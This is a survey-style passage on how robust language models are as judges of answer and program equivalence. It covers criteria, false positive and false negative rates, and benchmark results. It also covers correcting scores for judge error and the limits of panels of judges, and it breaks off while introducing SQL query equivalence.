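# The robustness of language models as judges of whether two outputs are equivalent

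## What is an equivalence judge, and what would make one robust?

An equivalence judge is a language model that reads two outputs and decides whether they count as the same under a stated criterion. Suppose the answer key for a mathematics test lists "1/2" and the model being tested replies "0.5". The reply is correct, but a program that compares the two strings character by character marks it wrong. Researchers therefore often use a second language model to make the comparison. They use its verdicts to score models on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and as rewards for training new models. Some methods also use the verdicts to group a model's sampled replies by meaning.

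### From string matching to language models

String matching works where the format leaves no room for variation. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) used it for AIME 2025, a maths competition in which every answer is an integer. They used a language model for their three other maths and science tests, where the same answer can take several forms. For maths, an intermediate option is software that compares two expressions by the rules of algebra, which would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that such rules often suffice for maths.

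Algebra can't check whether two answers in ordinary language are equivalent. An answer key may read "Federal Bureau of Investigation" while a model writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, warn that string rules for such cases both reject good matches and accept bad ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, had the same problem with numbers, percentages and names in questions about large document collections.

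*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck et al., 2022) studied two standard measures of answer equivalence: exact match, and a score from 0 to 1 for the words that two answers share. "Napoleon" scores 0 on both against the reference "Napoleon's", and so does "0.5–1.4 m" against "50–140 cm". But "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 on word overlap against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim in complexity theory and a wrong answer to the question. When people rated thousands of machine answers that did not exactly match a reference, they considered 55% of the pairs equivalent.

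### The judge as a function

An equivalence judge can be written as a function:

J(question, reference, candidate) → {yes, no}

The reference is the standard, and the candidate is the output being tested. The function includes the question because whether two outputs are equivalent can depend on it. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are equivalent answers to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", even though the two phrases mean different things.

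An equivalence judge most often compares a candidate answer with a reference from a trusted source, such as an answer key. Chandak and colleagues describe this comparison as a shortcut. The correct answers to a question form a set, usually far too large to list, and a benchmark stores one member. The judge only has to decide whether the candidate is equivalent to that member. Without a reference, the judge has to decide whether the candidate belongs to the set, which often means solving the problem itself. The shortcut does not always help. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, finding a loop in the candidate can be much easier than deciding whether the candidate and the reference network have the same structure.

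The other use compares two outputs when neither is a verified reference answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how unsure a model is of its answer by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating how widely the probability is spread over the groups. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy, a standard measure of spread, of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, so a single judgment that two answers are equivalent can make a model that seemed unsure look fairly confident. The paper compared answers using a small classifier trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. Prompted language models now make the same comparisons.

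Iwase and colleagues use equivalence verdicts both to mark sampled replies right or wrong against a key and to group the replies so that the most frequent answer can win a vote. At first, each tested model judged its own replies. When the team substituted Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on the same replies, fewer than 4% of the right-or-wrong labels changed on two maths tests, but between 9% and 17% changed on a set of science olympiad problems, where measured accuracy rose by as much as nine percentage points.

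Both uses differ from asking which of two outputs is better, the task in much of the research on language models as judges. A preference judge has to rank the outputs even when both are wrong or both are right in different words, whereas an equivalence judge has to decide which differences matter and can call the two outputs equivalent. Findings about preference judges therefore only suggest what might be true of equivalence judges.

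### Equivalent in what respect?

The question "are these equivalent?" has no answer without a criterion. Suppose two programs sort any list into the same order, but on a long list one takes a second and the other an hour. They are equivalent if the criterion is "same result on every input", but not if it is "same result in similar time".

Whether two pieces of prose are equivalent also depends on the criterion. The reference "Marie Curie" and the candidate "the physicist Marie Curie, who worked with her husband Pierre" match if the criterion is that both name the same person, but not if it is that both give the same information.

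An equivalence judge can also apply the wrong criterion without anyone having chosen it. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this has happened in methods that group sampled answers, which should check whether two answers state the same fact in response to the question. They tested the tools researchers usually borrow for this. A general sentence encoder, which scores how alike two texts are overall, gave a mean similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the one fact that mattered. Classifiers trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to detect factual equivalence. Replacing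 the borrowed tools with this encoder in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings.

### When "the same" is not an equivalence relation

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Reflexive means that everything is equivalent to itself. Symmetric means that if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. Transitive means that if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. An equivalence relation divides a collection into groups that don't overlap.

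Kuhn and colleagues use transitivity to make fewer comparisons. If all the answers in a group are interchangeable, each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each group. Ten answers that fall into two groups then need at most 17 comparisons, rather than one for each of the 45 pairs.

Many criteria in use deliberately lack symmetry or transitivity. Chandak and colleagues break symmetry by accepting a candidate that is more specific than the reference, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" does not match the reference "Labrador". Bulian and colleagues also define answer equivalence as a one-way relation, because a candidate that improves on the reference deserves full credit. Numerical tolerance breaks transitivity. Chandak and colleagues allow numbers to differ by less than 1%, so even a judge that applied their rule perfectly would match 100 with 100.9 and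 100.9 with 101.8, but not 100 with 101.8.

Whether an equivalence criterion needs to be symmetric, or can tolerate small differences, depends on its use. A teacher grading against an answer key doesn't need a symmetric criterion, because the key and the student's answer have different roles. When grouping answers, a criterion that works in only one direction or tolerates small differences is a defect, since the groups can then depend on which answer came first. Contradictory verdicts can be blamed on the judge only if the criterion requires consistency.

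### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt is the text that turns a general-purpose language model into an equivalence judge. The one that Chandak and colleagues print opens with an instruction to decide whether a response matches a "ground truth" answer. To match, the response must contain at least as much information as the ground truth, though it may be more specific or use other words, and a number must fall within the 1% tolerance. The question, the ground truth and the response follow. The prompt ends with instructions to check only for a match, not to assess whether the response is correct, and to finish with a 0 or a 1 inside answer tags.

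That makes five parts: criterion, question, reference, candidate and output format. Other teams fill them differently.

| Part | Chandak and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Iwase and colleagues, maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | At least the reference's information; numbers within 1% | Same value or meaning in any notation | Exactly the same numerical value |
| Question | Included | Included | Left out |
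| Reference | Labelled "Ground truth" | Labelled "Answer 2" | No answer marked as the reference |
| Candidate | Labelled "Response" | Labelled "Answer 1" | No answer marked as the candidate |
| Output format | 0 or 1, with optional reasoning first | Explanation, then yes or no | Yes or no only |

These choices can change the verdict, since "3.00" and "3.02" match under the first criterion but not under the third. The maths prompt, which follows the MathArena benchmark, includes a rule to return no if either answer is not numerical. But one of its worked examples counts "x+1" and "1+x" as a match, so a model could justify either verdict on "2x" and "x+x".

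### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of non-equivalent pairs that a judge calls equivalent, and the false negative rate is the share of equivalent pairs that it calls different. The leniency share is the proportion of the judge's errors that are false positives, so it shows which kind of error the judge makes more often.

Accuracy hides all of this when most pairs are of one kind. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs are equivalent. A judge that always answers yes is right on 90 pairs. A second judge that answers yes on 85 of the 90 equivalent pairs and on 4 of the 10 others is right on 91.

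| | Always yes | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 5.6% |
| Leniency share | 100% | 44% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.52 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the judge would match the truth if it gave its verdicts at random but at its usual rate. The first judge always returns yes and the truth is yes 90% of the time, so p_e is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the second judge, p_e is 0.812 and kappa is 0.52, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

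Chandak and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that computes chance agreement from the average of the judge's yes rate and the true one. They object that kappa, at a fixed level of agreement, rises as those two rates move apart. The choice hardly matters in the example, where the always-yes judge gets −0.05 on Scott's pi and the second judge again gets 0.52. Neither statistic shows the direction of the errors, so the two error rates are still needed.

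### Two demands of robustness

A robust judge must keep its verdict when something irrelevant changes and change it when something relevant does. A yes should remain a yes if the candidate "0.5" becomes "The answer is 0.5.", if someone rewords the instruction without altering the criterion, or if someone adds a sentence to the candidate to sway the judge. If "0.5" becomes "0.05", the yes should become a no.

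In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the two demands as invariance, the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of relevant edits that change it. Whether an edit is relevant depends on the criterion. A rewrite that makes a program faster is irrelevant under "same result on every input" but relevant under "similar running time". The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is relevant, since one extra zero can reverse the correct verdict, while a page of rewritten explanation around the same final answer may not change it.

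Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's invariance and sensitivity do not constrain each other. The always-yes judge, which they compare to a thermometer stuck at one reading, has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. It would get a perfect score in research that tests only invariance.

Real judges can also give steady verdicts while missing most of what they are meant to detect. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. With every judge held to an invariance of at least 0.90, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319, so roughly two out of three edits that should have changed the verdict did not. The sensitivity figure should not be applied to equivalence judges, because they have a second text to check against and often face plainer differences than a missing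 "may".

A judge can meet both demands and still be wrong. If it answered no for every equivalent pair and yes for every other pair, its verdicts would stay the same and change when they should, but all of them would be wrong. A judge that does this on only some pairs is harder to spot. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) guard against this when they test judges on picking the better of two answers. They show each judge the two answers in both orders and count it as robust on an item only if it picks the right answer both times. A judge that picks the same wrong answer both times fails, since they consider it no more fit for use than one whose choice changes with the order.

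## How often is the judge right when nobody is trying to fool it?

When given a reference answer, capable language models agree with human graders on more than 90% of ordinary question-and-answer pairs. On pairs that researchers pick because models disagree about them, the same judges' agreement with humans can drop to around 75%. Most of the evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the main studies can be compared because they all tested GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, but much stronger models are now available.

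### Ordinary pairs

Chandak and colleagues measured how closely model judges agree with humans when grading answers in ordinary language. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, removed the options and had four models answer freely. Human graders compared each response with the reference answer, often using web search and calculators. The researchers kept only questions that both graders thought had a single correct answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The larger Llama and DeepSeek judges agreed with a human grader about as closely as a second human did, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did nearly as well.

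The filter removed more than half of the questions and left a set weighted towards science and maths. If a question has several right answers, a judge given only one reference answer can compare the two accurately and still reject a correct reply.

Much of the judge's accuracy comes from having a reference answer. On competition maths problems whose answers software can check, DeepSeek-V3 reached a Scott's pi of 0.98 when it compared answers with the reference, but only 0.72 when it judged their correctness without it. A model about 400 times smaller reached 0.97 with the reference.

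In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions, using answers from 19 models on 24 datasets that covered multiple choice, maths, short answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled every sample twice, and people then labelled all the samples intended for testing. The team also added variants, such as the same answer in another notation, which brought the main test set to 6,122 samples. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 96.4% of them. Having it reason step by step before judging raised its accuracy to 97.0% and increased the cost by about half. On a second test set, drawn from datasets the team had held back, this reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy. Because GPT-4o helped label the samples, its scores may be inflated wherever the human annotators deferred to it.

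The same team trained its own verifiers, models that only check a candidate against a reference. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.9%.

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from 41 sources, had 22 models answer them, and used Llama 3.3 70B to pick two apparently correct and two apparently wrong answers to each. At least two people labelled every answer, and a third settled disagreements. The finished benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so a judge that always says yes scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 93.2% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 95.9%. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

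### Hard pairs

Yan and colleagues built a harder test, VerifyBench-Hard, from answers on which judges disagreed. They collected about 1.45 million answers from 18 models and had five strong judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, compare them with the references. They sampled 2,000 of the answers on which the judges split three to two, had people label them, and kept 1,000 after discarding unsuitable ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original test to 72.6% on the harder one.

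The way the pairs were selected explains much of the drop. When five judges split three to two, either two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such pairs can only be 40% to 60%, however good they are elsewhere. In the published results they average 61%, about the most the selection allows. GPT-4o wasn't used to select the pairs and did better, but its accuracy also fell, which suggests that many of the same pairs are difficult for it too. Because its 72.6% accuracy was measured on contested pairs, we can infer little from it about GPT-4o's error rate on a typical benchmark.

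The hard split also has a different balance of answers, with 709 of the 1,000 wrong. A judge that always said no would score 70.9%, less than two points below GPT-4o. Math-Verify, a widely used program that compares mathematical expressions by rule, scores 67.0% on VerifyBench but 76.0% on the hard split, where it beats GPT-4o. This is probably because it rejects most of what it can't match, and most answers in the hard split are wrong.

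Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, also looked for responses on which judges disagreed when they built VerifierBench, a benchmark with a confusingly similar name. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and discarded those on which Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several different prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and people labelled the others, mainly for the test set. GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the benchmark and GPT-4.1 scored 81.1%. CompassVerifier-32B, which the team trained for the task, scored 90.8%.

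The table shows how the same judges did on the four test sets. The last row gives the score for always answering no, for the test sets where the proportion of yes and no answers is known.

| Judge | xVerify test set | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 93.2% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 94.8% | 79.7% | 79.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 95.9% | 87.9% | – |
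| xVerify, smallest model | 96.9% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | – | 92.6% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
| Math-Verify | 65.9% | 67.0% | 76.0% | – |
| Always no | – | 50.0% | 70.9% | about 63% |

Trained verifiers do best on tests from their own developers. The smallest xVerify model scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on the xVerify test set but eleven points lower on VerifyBench. CompassVerifier-32B scores well above every general model on VerifierBench, which its developers built, but only ties with gpt-oss-120b on VerifyBench-Hard.

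### Trained verifiers against general models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided that home advantage by comparing verifiers they had not developed. Their AAAI conference paper uses a separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, with 3,989 expert-level questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. A single model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them at length, and two annotators and a reviewer labelled each answer. About 45% of the answers were correct.

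Whether trained verifiers beat general models depended on how much the judge could write. With a limit of eight tokens (word fragments), the trained verifiers were more accurate. The four xVerify models were 89% to 91% accurate overall when they read the full response, compared with 84% to 85% for the general Qwen2.5 models. With 4,000 tokens, enough to reason before the verdict, the general model Qwen3-14B reached 91.1%, just ahead of the best xVerify model at 90.9%.

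The two kinds of judge also made different mistakes. Under the eight-token limit, the xVerify models accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct maths answers, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92%. Qwen2.5-7B was still slightly less accurate on maths overall, because it also accepted more wrong answers.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) later reported a score in a similar range, averaging 93.05% on four benchmarks, above the published scores of the rule-based, trained and tool-using verifiers in its comparison. Such scores can leave out some of the hardest decisions. *AutoVerifier* notes that equivalence can depend on assumptions a question doesn't state, such as how much rounding is acceptable, and Liu and colleagues excluded numerical answers with unclear tolerances from VerifierBench.

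### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in forms they don't recognise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the verifiers that supply training rewards. In one study, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In another study, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. These were most often rejected because their language, formatting or notation differed from the reference.

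A checker's accuracy depends as much on its settings as on the software. One audit in the review tested four configurations of common maths checkers on the same rewritten reference answers, all certified as mathematically identical to the originals. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most permissive accepted 95.2%. For one configuration, white space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on input it was supposed to handle.

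Model judges tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 10.4%. A language model on the same problems had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%. VerifyBench-Hard contains more wrong answers than right ones, which fits this pattern. Yan and colleagues attribute the excess to larger models accepting wrong answers, though a starting pool with more wrong answers than right ones would also produce some of it.

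Both patterns have exceptions. The audit of maths checkers found a rule-based system that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A single model can also shift from one pattern to the other. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 83% of correct biology answers under the eight-token limit but only 29% when allowed 4,000 tokens.

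Ordinary language models also reject correct answers for much the same reasons as rule-based checkers. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a list of values because it was in a different order from the reference, or an equation because it wasn't simplified. GPT-4o judged 98% of single-choice answers correctly but only 78% of equations. Liu and colleagues note that judges also make the opposite mistake when a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, accepting an unsimplified answer because it is mathematically equal to the reference.

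Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model. Anyone choosing a judge therefore needs to measure both error rates on the answers it will grade.

### When the reference is wrong

A judge can compare two answers correctly and still give the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. In VerifierBench, annotators put about 7% of the samples in a separate "invalid" class. Wrong reference answers account for only part of that 7%, because the class also includes ambiguous questions and responses that were cut off or repetitive.

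In their review, Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's apparently wrong answers as deliberately wrong labels. On inspection, 16.4% of those answers were correct. Some had failed because the reference was incomplete, others because the equivalence check was faulty. Gupta and Joshi also report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large dataset of marked steps from maths solutions.

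A better judge can't fix errors in the reference answers. If 5% of the references are wrong, a judge that follows them will mark a perfect system wrong on about 5% of the questions. A judge that overrules the wrong references might score that system correctly, but it would no longer be judging whether the two answers are equivalent.

### What judge errors do to a benchmark score

Suppose a system's true accuracy is t. The judge accepts most of its correct answers, a share of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also accepts some of the wrong ones, a share equal to the false positive rate, FPR. Adding the two gives the accuracy that the benchmark reports:

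measured accuracy = (1 − FNR) × t + FPR × (1 − t) = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × t

If both error rates are 5%, a true score of 30% is measured as 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%, and a true score of 80% as 77%. The gap between the two scores is multiplied by 0.9, so it shrinks from 50 points to 45. VerifyBench has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so GPT-4o's 6.9% error there is the average of its two error rates. Its multiplier is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.069, or about 0.86, and a true gap of ten points would be measured as 8.6.

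A lenient judge inflates most scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a 30% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate. At those rates, a system that got every question wrong would still score 30%, and any system with a true accuracy below 75% would score too high.

Solving the formula for t gives the correction:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

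*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. People label a sample of answers, and the researcher uses the labels to measure how often the judge makes each of its two kinds of error. The formula then uses those rates to adjust the score for the full benchmark. In the example with 5% error rates, the measured 32% becomes (32% − 5%) / 0.9 = 30%, which is the true score.

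The correction becomes unreliable when researchers estimate the judge's error rates on one system's answers and apply them to another's. For example, suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time. The judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers from each, but it accepts 5% of the first system's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. The measured scores are 59% and 65%. Correcting both with the first system's error rates gives 60% and 66.7%, so the false gap grows from 6 points to 6.7. It grows because the formula divides by the multiplier, here 0.9, and a smaller multiplier would enlarge it more.

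Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's multiplier was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Both are very poor compared with GPT-4o's 0.86 on VerifyBench, so a distortion this large is unusual. But a smaller mismatch between multipliers could still reverse the order of two systems with nearly equal scores.

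Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from a model's accuracy on the human-labelled sample and refines that figure using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. It gives those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. It also requires a new set of human labels for every model tested.

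### Does a panel of judges help?

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can reduce errors, but only if the judges make mistakes on different pairs. Three judges that each err independently on 10% of pairs would produce a wrong majority on 2.8% of them. If all three err on the same pairs, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real models fall between these extremes. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven developers. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. This task is closely related to judging answer equivalence, since two statements mean the same when each follows from the other.

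For each judge, Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items it got wrong and then calculated how strongly the errors of every pair of judges were correlated. The average correlation was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

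Here k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires human labels.

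Some of the shared errors may come from the items, which Kohli chose to span low, medium and high levels of human disagreement. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. Using judges from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the judges' errors more alike.

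A panel of judges can still help when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. The panel outperformed every one of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

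The most useful addition may be a check that doesn't use a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can spot made-up citations and found that Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed the same 30 fakes. It suggests looking such references up in a database. For maths answers, a rule-based checker could help in a similar way. It is almost always right when it accepts an answer, so the language model would need to judge only the answers that the checker rejects.

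## How well do judges do where equivalence can be tested or proved?

GPT-4o was right on more than 93% of ordinary answer pairs in two of the tests above, but on only 65% of pairs in a large test of computer programs, where guessing scores 50%. Newer models catch more bugs, but GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, rejects almost half of the pairs in which two correct programs solve the same problem in different ways. In formal mathematics, software can check a proof that two statements are equivalent, but such a proof can exist even when the statements are unrelated.

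### Why these tests are cleaner

To check a judge's verdict on an ordinary answer, researchers usually need people to decide the correct one. Programs and database queries allow a more exact criterion, such as the same output on every valid input or the same result on every possible database. A single input or database on which the results differ proves, without human judgment, that a pair is not equivalent.

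Proving that two programs are equivalent is harder than proving that they differ, because matching outputs on a million inputs do not rule out a difference on the next one. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Researchers therefore build pairs whose relationship they already know. They may rewrite a program with a tool that preserves its behaviour, or introduce a bug and confirm that the program now fails a test.

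### Programs

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs written in Python, C, x86-64 assembly or CUDA, which runs on graphics processors. Each of its six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs.

Each C pair consisted of a randomly generated program and a copy with some code deleted. The pair was equivalent if the deleted code could never run and non-equivalent if it did run. For CUDA, the equivalent pairs came from a compiler that arranged the same calculation in different ways to make it faster, and the non-equivalent pairs came from different calculations. The assembly pairs came from a superoptimizer, a program that searches for a faster version of some code and proves that the new version does the same thing. Versions that failed a test were used for the non-equivalent pairs.

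The Python pairs came from programming contests. A pair counted as equivalent if both programs were accepted solutions to the same problem, and as non-equivalent if one was accepted and the other rejected. These labels are less certain than a proof, because a faulty program can pass a contest's tests.

The two programs in one of the C pairs look almost identical. Both have an array b and a separate variable c, which starts at 0. The first sets c to 1 only if b and c have the same memory address, which they never do, so c stays at 0. The second replaces that condition with "true", so c becomes 1. The pair is non-equivalent because the prompt for this category requires both programs to hold the same values at every corresponding point. But neither program prints anything and both return 0, so they would be equivalent if the prompt required only the same output on every input.

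In one assembly pair, by contrast, the two programs look quite different, but the superoptimizer proved that they return the same result for every input. Both count the 1s in the binary form of a number. One checks the bits in a loop, while the other uses a single processor instruction that returns the count directly. For 13, which is 1101 in binary, both return 3.

The table gives the accuracy of the 17 models that the team tested, all released by January 2025.

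| Category | Mean of 17 models | GPT-4o | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, variables renamed | 76.4% | 87.0% | 91.5% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Python, different solutions | 67.3% | 71.0% | 84.2% (o3-mini) |
| Python, different solutions and variables renamed | 67.0% | 73.8% | 83.2% (o3-mini) |
| Assembly | 65.8% | 65.2% | 84.5% (o3-mini) |
| CUDA | 52.4% | 49.5% | 62.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| C, code deleted | 47.9% | 43.2% | 68.8% (o3-mini) |
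| All pairs | 62.8% | 65.0% | 78.0% (o3-mini) |

Models did best when only the names of variables had changed. On the CUDA pairs they mostly answered "not equivalent". OpenAI's o3-mini gave that answer for 72.5% of the equivalent pairs and 90.5% of the others. Its predecessor o1-mini gave it for 97.5% and 99%, so its answers barely depended on whether a pair was equivalent.

Li, Wei and colleagues attribute this bias to the compiler, which rearranges a program so heavily that equivalent versions look unrelated. The low false positive rate is also less impressive than it seems, because the non-equivalent CUDA programs perform different calculations and a judge could often reject them on appearance. In a small follow-up that supports this, the team took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had accepted and removed a command that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so that one thread could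 read data before another had finished writing it. The model still accepted the pair, and did so again when the team removed a different waiting command instead. It recognised both bugs only after a hint that such commands were missing.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its overall accuracy from 65.0% to 62.5%, but the top three models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini) were all trained to reason at length before answering. The scores are therefore a better guide to the models of early 2025 than to later ones, which have had much more of this training.

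### Small changes to a program

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, tested subtler differences and included two newer models. Their benchmark, CETBench, also starts with Python solutions from programming contests. A program then applies one to five small changes of seven possible types to each pair.

Every type of change has a harmless and a harmful version. For an instruction of the form "if A, do X, otherwise do Y", the harmless version reverses the condition and swaps X and Y, so the behaviour stays the same, while the harmful version only reverses the condition. The team ran the contest's tests on the changed programs and discarded "harmless" changes that made a program fail and "harmful" ones that did not.

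The table shows how often three models gave the correct verdict.

| Pair | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a program, one broken | No | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Two copies of a program, harmless changes | Yes | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Two different correct solutions, unchanged | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 53.8% |
| Two different correct solutions, harmless changes | Yes | 71.8% | 70.7% | 54.8% |
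| A correct and an incorrect solution, unchanged | No | 67.2% | 86.9% | 85.2% |

Mistral-7B (a small model from 2024), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each accepted at least 99% of the pairs of identical copies as equivalent. A judge should reject every pair once a bug is planted in one copy, but Mistral-7B still accepted 99.8% of them. GPT-4o accepted 19% and GPT-5.1 accepted 7%, so the older results overstate how often newer judges miss a planted bug.

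The newer models have not made the same progress on programs that look different. GPT-5.1 rejected 46% of the pairs of different correct solutions, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. This may be partly because programs labelled equivalent can give different outputs on inputs the contest doesn't allow. Suppose a contest asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is at least 1. One program adds the numbers in a loop and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both are correct, but if n is −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. The CETBench prompts leave out the contest problem, so they don't rule out negative numbers, and a careful judge could answer no because of this difference. The prompts for EquiBench's Python pairs include the problem, which removes this ambiguity.

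A judge can also correctly reject a pair for the wrong reason. When a bug was planted in one of two solutions that used different methods, GPT-5.1 rejected 92.6% of the pairs, but it also rejected about half of the same pairs without the bug, when they were equivalent. Oza and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found many cases where a model correctly rejected a pair but missed the planted bug and blamed the difference in method instead.

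Some bugs were also easier to find than others. One harmful change renames a variable in some places but not everywhere. When the team left out all renaming, GPT-4o's accuracy on broken copies fell from 81.0% to 75.5%. With renaming included, asking it to reason first lowered that accuracy from 81.0% to 65.5%.

### Database queries under a strict and a loose criterion

Many systems translate a user's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their developers need to know whether the generated query is equivalent to a reference query. The usual check, called execution match, runs both queries on a test database and compares the results. It can accept a wrong query if the database contains no record that exposes the error, and it can reject a useful query for returning an extra column.

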